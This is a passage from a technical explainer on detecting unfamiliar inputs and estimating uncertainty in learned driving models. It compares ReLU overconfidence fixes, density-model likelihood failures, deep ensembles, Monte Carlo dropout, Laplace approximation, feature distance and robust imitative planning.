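The sign of $d$ depends on the weights in the outermost region, where few or no recordings constrain it. Two networks that fit the recordings equally well could therefore extrapolate in opposite ways. This makes a trajectory model less predictable than a classifier, whose confidence, by the theorem, rises towards certainty in nearly every direction. If the spread does shrink, the best plan's score rises, and an alarm triggered by low scores would be least likely to go off. Networks with layer normalisation or saturating units level off instead of extrapolating, so the argument hardly applies to them.

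### A roundabout is not a magnified junction

Camera pixels have a fixed range, so a car never encounters a training scene with its pixel values multiplied by a thousand. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. They still tried the construction on images, scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident and then moving the pixels back into the valid range. Ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. However, these images are altered noise and do not resemble street scenes.

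The same kind of network gave less extreme confidence values on more natural images. One trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. Using confidence to pick out the house numbers gave an AUROC of 85%. The network was overconfident on images it could not classify correctly, but its confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish them from familiar ones.

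This milder overconfidence has causes closer to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a network learns only the features that help with its task. A network that has learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

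If a driving model recognises junctions by the way the kerb curves away, the entry to the first roundabout it encounters may produce almost the same internal features as a junction. The model would then process the roundabout as a familiar junction. It computes both the mean and the spread from those features, so neither can reflect a difference that is missing from them.

A spurious cue can have the same effect. Suppose that in the training town, the expert nearly always followed the car ahead. A model could learn to rely mostly on that car and very little on the road layout. There is also a car ahead at the roundabout, so the model gives a confident output based on the car rather than the roundabout.

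To estimate how much information the features lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. This suggests that scale has not removed the problem, but Li and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

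They also tested detectors based on the output probabilities of 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted more than 90% of the unfamiliar examples on two other collections of sentence pairs. One of these collections has the same task and the same three answers, so many of the confident answers there may have been right.

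Confidence in an unfamiliar scene is a fault only when the answer is likely to be wrong, which complicates any count of overconfident outputs. Engineers want a driving model to handle an ordinary junction in a new town as confidently as one in the training town. Li and colleagues point out that many architectures are designed to keep their predictions stable under superficial changes, which makes those predictions a poor signal that something has changed.

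### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues proposed a fix that does not change the architecture. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the objective penalises high confidence in any class on these images. In the stronger version, an inner search alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, and training then lowers the confidence on the altered image.

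Training with noise lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object. The training did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones, and a roundabout probably resembles a junction more than it resembles noise.

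The repair does not guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the repaired network is still a ReLU network. After the repair, the researchers typically had to magnify noise by a factor of 45.3, up from 8.1, before the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the typical factor did not change.

A related method, outlier exposure, uses real images in place of noise. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as corrupted images. This could be a bad tradeoff for driving, since the car might drive worse in rain in exchange for being less confident at unfamiliar roundabouts.

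### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network but replace the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution, centred on the trained values. For two classes, let $\phi$ be the features that enter the last layer, $\mu$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Averaging over the weights approximately replaces the logit $\mu \cdot \phi$ with

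$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

Far from the data, the numerator and the square root in the denominator both grow in proportion to the features. Their ratio therefore levels off, and the probability stays below a bound less than 1. The sign of the logit never changes, so the network makes the same choices as before.

In the earlier example, the gap grew by 0.5 per unit of distance. If that slope has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is 70% at distance 2 and 83% at distance 20, and it barely rises beyond that. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the limit is 99.99999%. The theorem therefore guarantees a limit, but the limit is useful only if the weights are uncertain enough. Kristiadi and colleagues adjust that uncertainty by choosing a prior width that gives high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on noise.

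For pairs of easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, the change raised the AUROC for detecting greatly magnified noise from 11% to 99.5%. The proof covers only two classes, and results were mixed with more than two. A ten-class network trained on handwritten digits was still 99.9% confident on magnified noise, with an AUROC of 9.6%, although an approximation that covers all the layers and needs more computation reached 97.3%. The gain was small on ordinary unfamiliar images. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

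More data from familiar classes can make a distribution over the weights less useful for detecting unfamiliar ones, because the data narrows the distribution. Li and colleagues gave a Bayesian last layer more and more examples of three familiar classes, and its ability to detect other classes fell towards that of a point estimate. Their network had fixed features and only one uncertain layer, so the decline may be slower in a network with a distribution over all its weights.

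### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues keep a single parameter setting and add a "none of the above" class. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features, plus a constant. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the extra class's logit eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then approach a probability of 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class has the highest probability far out along almost every ray.

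Suppose that, at distance $r$, the two original classes in the example have logits of $0.5r$ and 0, and the extra class has a logit of $0.05r^2 - 3$. The leading original class still has a probability of 72% at distance 2, but by distance 20 the extra class has 99.9%.

In tests on five image datasets, this method caught every far-away input while accepting 95% of familiar ones. A standard network missed at least 99% of the far-away inputs. On more realistic unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the method missed 6% and the standard network missed 51%. The squared features probably contributed little to this second result, because a plain "none of the above" class missed 5.7% after training on the same 300,000 miscellaneous images as the method's extra class.

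The choice of training outliers strongly affects which unfamiliar inputs a network rejects. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where collecting representative outliers is unrealistic, because unexpected events differ from one another.

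All three repairs were developed and tested on classifiers, so their guarantees do not automatically extend to a model that predicts trajectories. Even so, the extra class is another counterexample to the broad claim, because it lets a network with a single parameter setting provably flag inputs that are far enough from the training data.

### Modelling the scenes themselves

A learned expert model does not output how common a scene is. We can train a second model to estimate this as $p(x)$, but distrusting the first model whenever $p(x)$ is low can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) show in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trace the idea back to 1994.

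Researchers trained a normalising flow, an invertible network that gives an exact density for every image, on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image on average. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later test in which the likelihood from such a flow had an AUROC of 6.4% on this pair of datasets, far worse than guessing.

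Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not fix this, because the effect occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, so uncertainty about the parameters does not seem to be the main cause.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so they "sit inside" the photographs. For example, suppose each familiar input consists of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Even a perfect model of the familiar data gives the foreign inputs a log-density about 1,150 nats higher on average, because they lie closer to the peak. The researchers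 could also raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer. Fog also reduces contrast, so a density model of road scenes might rate a foggy street as more likely than a clear one.

In the same calculation, almost all familiar samples lie about 55 units from the centre, and foreign ones about 28. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set, and the point of highest density lies well outside it. A detector could therefore flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about whether this geometry explains the failure on real images. Some researchers blame errors in the fitted density, and others say that low-level features, which are similar across datasets, affect the likelihood much more than the content of the image does.

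Li and colleagues make a more basic objection. Deciding whether $x$ came from another source requires comparing its density under that source with its density under the familiar one, and $p(x)$ gives only the latter. A better density model may even be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When they deliberately moved a density model of image features away from its best fit, detection steadily improved. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained density models mostly outperform fully trained ones.

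*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists many proposed corrections, including likelihood ratios, adjustments for image complexity and tests of typicality, and objects that they all reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers. One correction uses model uncertainty by training several density models and penalising inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. This uses more information than the simple average that failed for Nalisnick and colleagues.

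The failure is much less common outside raw images. Kim and colleagues tested a normalising flow on 47 datasets of tabular records, most with fewer than 100 features. Its average AUROC of 85.8% was the best of 14 methods. They attribute the difference from raw images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. They counted a failure only when most rival methods did clearly better, a lenient definition that excluded one dataset on which the flow scored below 50%. They also tried the flow on compact features extracted from images and text, where the AUROC ranged from 95% for CIFAR-10 to 50% for a set of film reviews.

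For driving, these results favour estimating the density of a short summary of the scene rather than of the raw sensor data. The lidar grid in the original deep imitative model has 40,000 cells, so it is much closer to the image case than to the tabular one. But a summary can leave out whatever distinguishes a roundabout from a junction, and a density model of that summary would then miss the difference.

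## Methods for estimating model uncertainty: ensembles, dropout, Laplace and feature distance

Measuring disagreement requires several plausible parameter settings, but ordinary training produces only one. Deep ensembles get others by training additional networks. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network, and the Laplace approximation places a distribution around the trained weights of one network. Feature-distance methods measure how far a scene lies from the training data, without a posterior over the network's parameters.

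Ensembles, dropout and Laplace only approximate the posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) cites experiments that computed a reference posterior with a very computationally intensive sampling method and confirmed that approximations needing little computation often differ substantially from it. A Bayesian derivation is therefore weak evidence that a method's estimates are right.

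### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the standard recipe, with five networks as the default. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the whole dataset in its own random order. It outputs a distribution, described, for example, by a mean and a variance, and training usually maximises the likelihood of the recorded outcomes. At run time, all five networks receive the same input, and the ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of their distributions.

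The disagreement is then the variance of the five means or, for whole trajectories, the variance of the members' five scores for a plan. Robust imitative planning (Filos et al.) combines those scores before choosing a plan.

An engineer can also give each member a resampled dataset by drawing $N$ examples at random from the $N$ available, allowing repeats. Each example has a $1-(1-1/N)^N$ chance of appearing at least once, or about 63% for large $N$. With the 60,701 scenes of the original deep imitative model, each member would see about 38,400 different scenes. Resampling adds variety but leaves each member with less to learn from. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made performance worse, and that random starting weights and random data order were enough. The starting weights seem to contribute most of the variety. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models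 in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* and found that varying the data order as well as the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4%.

Training, storing and running five networks takes five times as much compute and memory as one, although they can run in parallel. An ensemble this small can also miss disagreement by chance. Suppose 80% of training runs produce a network that drives straight across the roundabout's island, and 20% produce one that goes around it. All five members cross the island with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the ensemble would then show almost no disagreement.

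### Why members agree on familiar scenes

The training loss penalises every ensemble member for departing from the recordings, so members that fit the recordings well must make similar predictions for the recorded scenes. If the recordings contain no roundabouts, the loss does not depend on what the members predict at one, so their predictions there can differ but are not guaranteed to.

A linear model shows why ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar scenes. Suppose each member predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is 0 in every training scene and 1 at a roundabout. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so training never changes $w_2$. All members converge to the same $w_1$ and make identical predictions at junctions, but each keeps its initial $w_2$. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the members' predictions at the roundabout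 have variance $\alpha^2$.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general result for noise-free linear models with more weights than training points. The ensemble's variance at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $Px$ is the part of $x$ orthogonal to all the training inputs. The exact Bayesian variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $\tau$ is the prior's standard deviation. In a test with 60 weights, 20 training points and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

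The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly in this model, but the size of its estimate depends on $\alpha$, which engineers usually choose to make training work well. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the estimate is 100 times too small. If all members start with $w_2 = 0$, they agree completely at the roundabout. The common practice of penalizing large weights has a similar effect because it pulls $w_2$ towards zero in every member. Deep networks are not linear, so an ensemble of them isn't guaranteed to rank inputs correctly.

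### A regret bound that depends on diversity

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, derived a performance guarantee that depends on how much ensemble members disagree in unfamiliar states. They wanted to fix a known weakness of behavioural cloning. A small mistake can take a cloned policy into a state missing from the demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes. If the policy's error on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, its regret (its total cost over $T$ steps minus the expert's) can be as large as $T^2\varepsilon$.

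The DRIL algorithm first trains an ensemble of policies on resampled demonstrations. It then trains one more policy to imitate the expert while avoiding actions whose probability the ensemble members disagree about. The second objective applies in states the new policy reaches by itself and pushes it back towards familiar ones. DRIL needs no further input from the expert, but the new policy has to run in its environment during training, which for driving would probably mean a simulator.

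The regret of the resulting policy satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le 3u\kappa\varepsilon T, \qquad \kappa = \min_{U}\frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how close training gets to the best possible policy, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $\alpha(U)/\beta(U)$ over all choices of a set $U$ of states to treat as familiar. The term $\alpha(U)$ (unrelated to the starting weights above) measures how thinly the demonstrations cover $U$. It is the largest factor by which any available policy could visit a state in $U$ more often than the expert does. The term $\beta(U)$ measures how much the ensemble members disagree outside $U$. It is the smallest variance, over all actions in all states outside $U$, of the probabilities that the members assign to an action. So $\kappa$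 is small if there is a set $U$ such that the demonstrations are concentrated on the states in $U$ and the members disagree about every state outside it.

Brantley and colleagues calculate $\kappa$ for a problem with three states and two actions, in which the expert never visits the third state. They treat the other two states as familiar. No policy can visit either more often than the expert does, so $\alpha$ is 1. With no data on the third state, the members' probabilities for an action there are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of about 1/12. So $\kappa$ is at most about 12. A wrong action costs 1, so $u = 1$. For $T = 500$, the bound is $18{,}000\,\varepsilon$, compared with $250{,}000\,\varepsilon$ for behavioural cloning.

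If the ensemble is less diverse, and the members' probabilities in the third state all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the variance falls to 1/1,200 and $\kappa$ rises to 1,200. The bound becomes $1{,}800{,}000\,\varepsilon$, much worse than the one for cloning. Moving the third state inside the boundary would not help, because the expert never visits it, so $\alpha$ would be infinite. If the members agree completely in that state, $\beta$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

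Because $\beta$ is a minimum, agreement in a single unfamiliar state can make the bound too loose to be useful, however much the members disagree elsewhere. The policy may still perform well, since the bound is an upper limit. The variance of 1/12 comes from an exact posterior with separate parameters for each state, whereas neural networks share parameters across states. Training on junctions could therefore make all the members confident about the same wrong action at a roundabout.

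In 500 runs of the three-state problem, DRIL's regret stayed low even with one demonstration, while cloning occasionally did very badly. DRIL also beat cloning on most of six Atari games, often by a wide margin. It performed about as well as cloning on five of six simulated control tasks, and better on the sixth when there were few demonstrations. These results suggest that the ensembles were diverse enough for the tasks, although the researchers calculated $\kappa$ only for the three-state problem.

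### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to a 2016 paper by Gal and Ghahramani, leaves it on. The network processes the same scene $K$ times, with different units set to zero each time, and the spread of the $K$ predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

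Dropout requires training and storing only one network. At run time it can take as much computation as an ensemble of $K$ networks, although the layers before the first dropout layer need to run only once.

The spread depends on the dropout rate $p$, the probability that a unit is missing. In the earlier regression $y = wx + \varepsilon$, suppose dropout removes the input with probability $p$ and divides it by $1-p$ when it stays, which keeps its average unchanged. Minimising the average squared error then gives a slope of $(1-p)\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the ordinary estimate, and the predictions at $x$ have variance

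$$\big[(1-p)\hat w x\big]^2\,\frac{p}{1-p} = p(1-p)\,\hat w^2x^2.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 almost triples this variance, even though the data are the same. With ten times as many data points, the true epistemic variance falls from $x^2/10$ to $x^2/100$, but the dropout variance stays about the same. If $\hat w$ is zero, the dropout variance is zero no matter how few data points there are.

A large network can adapt to dropout in ways that one weight cannot, and engineers can tune the rate on held-out data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make a related objection to untuned rates, arguing that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. In their experiments, separately trained networks matched or clearly outperformed dropout. Dropout can still be good enough for some purposes,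 since DRIL also worked well with a dropout-based ensemble.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has finished training, usually at a maximum a posteriori estimate $\hat\theta$. The log-posterior has zero slope at its peak, so near the peak it is approximately

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\hat\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

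The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the negative log-posterior. Up to a constant, the expression is the logarithm of a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide in directions where such a change barely affects the fit.

At run time, one can draw several sets of weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each. Alternatively, treating the prediction as approximately linear in the weights gives an epistemic variance of $g^\top H^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights. This calculation recovered the epistemic variance missing from the point estimate in the earlier regression.

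The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, but the full Hessian is too large to use in practice. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. Practical versions approximate the Hessian with products of much smaller matrices or treat only the last layer as uncertain, as Kristiadi and colleagues did. The last-layer version adds very little run time, but it cannot represent uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

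A more basic limitation is that the Gaussian covers only parameters near one solution. If one training run produces a network that crosses the island and another produces one that goes round it, a Gaussian centred on the first may give almost no weight to the second.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this matters. They trained language models part of the way, then trained copies separately on the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate networks would have, and copies that share the first 90% of training lose about 82%. The researchers think this limitation likely applies to any method built around one solution, including Laplace. However, they did not test Laplace, and its Gaussian can extend beyond the parameter settings that further training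 would reach.

### Distance from the training data in feature space

Feature-distance methods, such as the detector of Mukhoti and colleagues, use a single trained network's internal features to estimate how familiar a scene is.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, applied the idea to a learned expert model for a simulated robot arm, which chooses actions from camera images, a written instruction and the arm's state. They first ran observations from the training demonstrations through the finished network and stored the features. They then rescaled the features, so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation would not dominate the distances. The similarity of two rescaled feature vectors $z$ and $z'$ is $k(z,z') = \exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.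 For a new observation with features $z$, the uncertainty score is

$$u(z) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between the new observation and the stored ones, $K$ contains the similarities among the stored ones, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one stored observation and $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 for a new observation identical to the stored one, 0.63 for one at distance $\ell$ from it, and over 0.999 for one at distance $3\ell$.

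Calculating the score does not require the expert's actions or any change to the policy. With about 1,500 stored observations, setup took well under a second once the features were available. The matrix $K$ grows with the square of the number of observations. Storing all 60,701 scenes of the original deep imitative model would give it 3.7 billion entries, so an engineer would probably store a subset.

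Keller and colleagues compared feature distance with ensembles of two policies. Feature distance took 0.8 minutes of processor time to score 500 starting situations, while a leading ensemble score took 38.8 minutes. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.77 for feature distance and 0.75 for the ensemble. However, counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82, so the comparison mainly tests whether a score can recognise tasks that the demonstrations cover. For predicting which starting situations within a task would lead to failure, feature distance had an AUROC of 57% and the ensemble 55%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

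Feature distance can also flag harmless changes. It distinguished a heavily reworded instruction from the original with an AUROC of 99%, even though the correct actions were the same. The ensemble had much the same problem, with an AUROC of 95%.

The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar scene has familiar features. Researchers call this feature collapse, and no distance formula can correct it. The training constraint of Mukhoti and colleagues makes it less likely. Keller and colleagues, however, wanted their method to work with any trained policy, so they left the policy unchanged and had to rely on its features being distinct enough.

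### Errors that all members share

For any ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $f_i$ and average prediction $\bar f$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

Suppose five ensemble members predict that the expert will be 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres to the side, but the expert is at 5 metres. The variance of the predictions is 0.004 m², so an alarm based on disagreement would almost certainly not go off, even though the squared error of their mean is 9 m².

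Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they all have the same architecture and learn from the same data. If every member has picked up the same spurious cue, such as the car ahead, they will agree at the roundabout even if that car is about to drive into the island. Adding more members of the same kind would not help, because a larger ensemble only estimates the same wrong average more precisely.

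*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, in networks for data arranged as connected nodes, ensemble members that started from different weights ended up with nearly the same predictions. They still agreed when the inputs changed and errors grew. On these changed inputs, the ensemble improved on a single network's log-likelihood by less than 3%.

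One possible remedy is to reward ensemble members for disagreeing during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, and disagreement increased, but the individual members became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Much of the extra disagreement therefore reflected the members' lower accuracy.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Several studies have found that ensemble members disagree less as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* describes ensembles of ten small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, disagreement fell on both familiar digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same, but detection of the clothing improved slightly. Detection can still work when disagreement falls overall, as long as familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce different amounts of it, but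 an alarm threshold chosen for a smaller network might not work for a larger one. The paper also cites a study of similar networks, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images, in which detection became significantly worse as the networks grew.

The proposed explanation is that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. Two large ensembles with members drawn from the same source give nearly the same average prediction, so two very wide networks might do the same. When the researcher selected ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide network, they disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the entropy of the original network's output detected clothing better than the entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction. The experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

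Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how disagreement between ensemble members changes with the size of language models, using 72 comparisons between public models as well as 35 settings of their own smaller models. They measured disagreement by how much the error in predicting text fell when they pooled the members' predictions. Disagreement shrank in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%.

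The error that remained after pooling fell faster than disagreement did, by about 32% to 53% for the same increase in size, so disagreement made up a growing share of the reducible error even as it shrank. That growing share is more encouraging than the fall in disagreement alone, but its size depends on an uncertain estimate of how well a perfect model could predict the text. Disagreement also fell with size on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where it could be several times higher than on ordinary text.

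Longer training can remove disagreement too. Young constructed a problem in which a hidden coin toss decides whether the probability of an outcome is 10% or 90%, and the available data contain no information about the toss. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. As training increased 3,000-fold, the disagreement in ensembles of eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats. The networks trained on many versions of the problem, so they all learned that the best prediction was 50%. Because they agreed, their epistemic uncertainty looked aleatoric. By contrast, an ensemble that learns to drive from one fixed set of recordings is closer to the linear model in which members keep their initial differences.

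None of these studies used driving models, so the rate at which disagreement falls may be different for them.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Networks to train | Extra run time | What raises the estimate | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 | 4 more full passes, which can run in parallel | Separately trained networks make different predictions | All members share the same error |
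| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $K-1$ more passes through the layers after the first dropout | The prediction changes when units are missing | The spread depends on the dropout rate and may not shrink with more data |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | A small matrix calculation for the last layer; repeated passes or gradients for the whole network | The prediction depends on weights that the data constrain poorly | It covers only the surroundings of one solution |
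| Feature distance | 1 | A comparison with stored features | The scene's features are far from those of training scenes | An unfamiliar scene can have familiar features |

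## Experiments in a driving simulator

Robust imitative planning (RIP) scores each plan with every model in an ensemble of deep imitative models. It uses these scores to choose a plan and to warn when the scores for it differ widely. Filos and colleagues tested both uses in the CARLA simulator, on kinds of road absent from the training data. Their results are fairly good evidence that combining the scores improves driving on such roads, and weaker evidence that the warning works.

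### Combining the scores

A planner with one deep imitative model looks for the plan with the highest sum of an imitation score and a goal score. RIP keeps the goal score but replaces the imitation score with a combination of $K$ scores, one from each member of the ensemble:

$$y_{\text{RIP}} = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\bigoplus_{k=1}^{K} \log q(y \mid x; \theta_k) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\Big].$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for the rule that combines the $K$ scores into one. The worst-case version of RIP takes the lowest score, and the averaging version takes the mean. Filos and colleagues also tried the highest score as an optimistic baseline.

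The worst-case rule comes from robust control, where the planner assumes the least favourable model that the evidence still allows. But a single badly trained network can then determine which plan is chosen by giving every sensible plan a low score. Filos and colleagues suggest softer rules for such cases, such as one based on several of the lowest scores together.

The search for a plan uses the same gradient ascent as before, except that every model scores the trajectory at each step. In their plain-language account, Filos and colleagues print a short program for this loop, with plans of eight points and 20 gradient steps per plan. Its worst-case and best-case options appear to be swapped, because the "worst case" option minimises the smallest of the negated scores, which is the same as maximising the highest score. The program is only an illustration, so the experiments may not have the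 same error.

RIP combines the models' scores before it chooses a plan, so every model has evaluated the plan that RIP returns. If each model chose its own plan and the planner then averaged the plans, the result could run into an obstacle, as the average of a left and a right turn can in plain behavioural cloning.

The warning signal is the variance of the scores for a plan across the ensemble:

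$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_{k}\big[\log q(y \mid x; \theta_k)\big].$$

### Three plans and three models

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A car reaches its first roundabout with three candidate plans. Plans A and B cut across the central island along different lines, and plan C goes around it. All three reach the goal equally well, so the choice depends only on their imitation scores.

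| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 | 12.7 |
| Plan B | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6 | 12.7 |
| Plan C | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 | 0.2 |

A planner using only model 1 would choose plan A, which the other two models score at −9 and −8. With only model 2, it would choose plan B, which the other two also score very low. The worst-case and averaging versions of RIP both choose plan C, although only one model scores it highest. Under the optimistic rule, A and B tie for first because each has a highest score of −1.

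The averaging version uses the mean of the log-likelihoods, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the densities, whereas the Bayesian model average described earlier is their ordinary mean. A single very low density greatly reduces the geometric mean but barely changes the ordinary mean, so the two rules can choose different plans. In this example, the ordinary mean is $(e^{-1}+e^{-9}+e^{-8})/3 = 0.123$ for plan A, the same for plan B, and 0.039 for plan C, so a planner that maximised the Bayesian average would drive across the island. The geometric means are 0.0025 for A and B and 0.036 for C, so the averaging version chooses C.

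Filos and colleagues present the averaging version of RIP as an application of Bayesian decision theory. That is defensible if the goal is to maximise the average log-likelihood. But in the 2019 workshop paper, Tigas and colleagues listed the logarithm of the summed densities as a "soft optimistic" baseline, and this rule ranks plans exactly as an equally weighted Bayesian average does. So when the averaging version drives well, its caution is probably part of the reason.

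RIP chooses plan C, whose variance in the table is only 0.2, so an alarm based on the chosen plan would probably not go off, even though two of the three models, used alone, would have crossed the island. This is fine if plan C is in fact safe. But because the planner tends to choose plans with low variance, $u(y)$ for the chosen plan is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. Also computing the variance for the plan each model would choose alone would reveal the disagreement here.

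The variance also depends on how narrow the predicted spreads are. Suppose two models predict positions one metre apart, and a plan follows the first model's prediction exactly. If both models have a spread of one metre, their scores differ by 0.5 and the variance is 0.06. If both have a spread of ten centimetres, the same one-metre disagreement makes the scores differ by 50, and the variance is 625. An engineer therefore has to set the alarm threshold from data, and may need to set it again after retraining.

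### The CARNOVEL benchmark

In 2019, Tigas and colleagues had the models plan in stored scenes and used a map to check whether the plans left the road, without executing them. For the 2020 paper, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in which the planner controls the car, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

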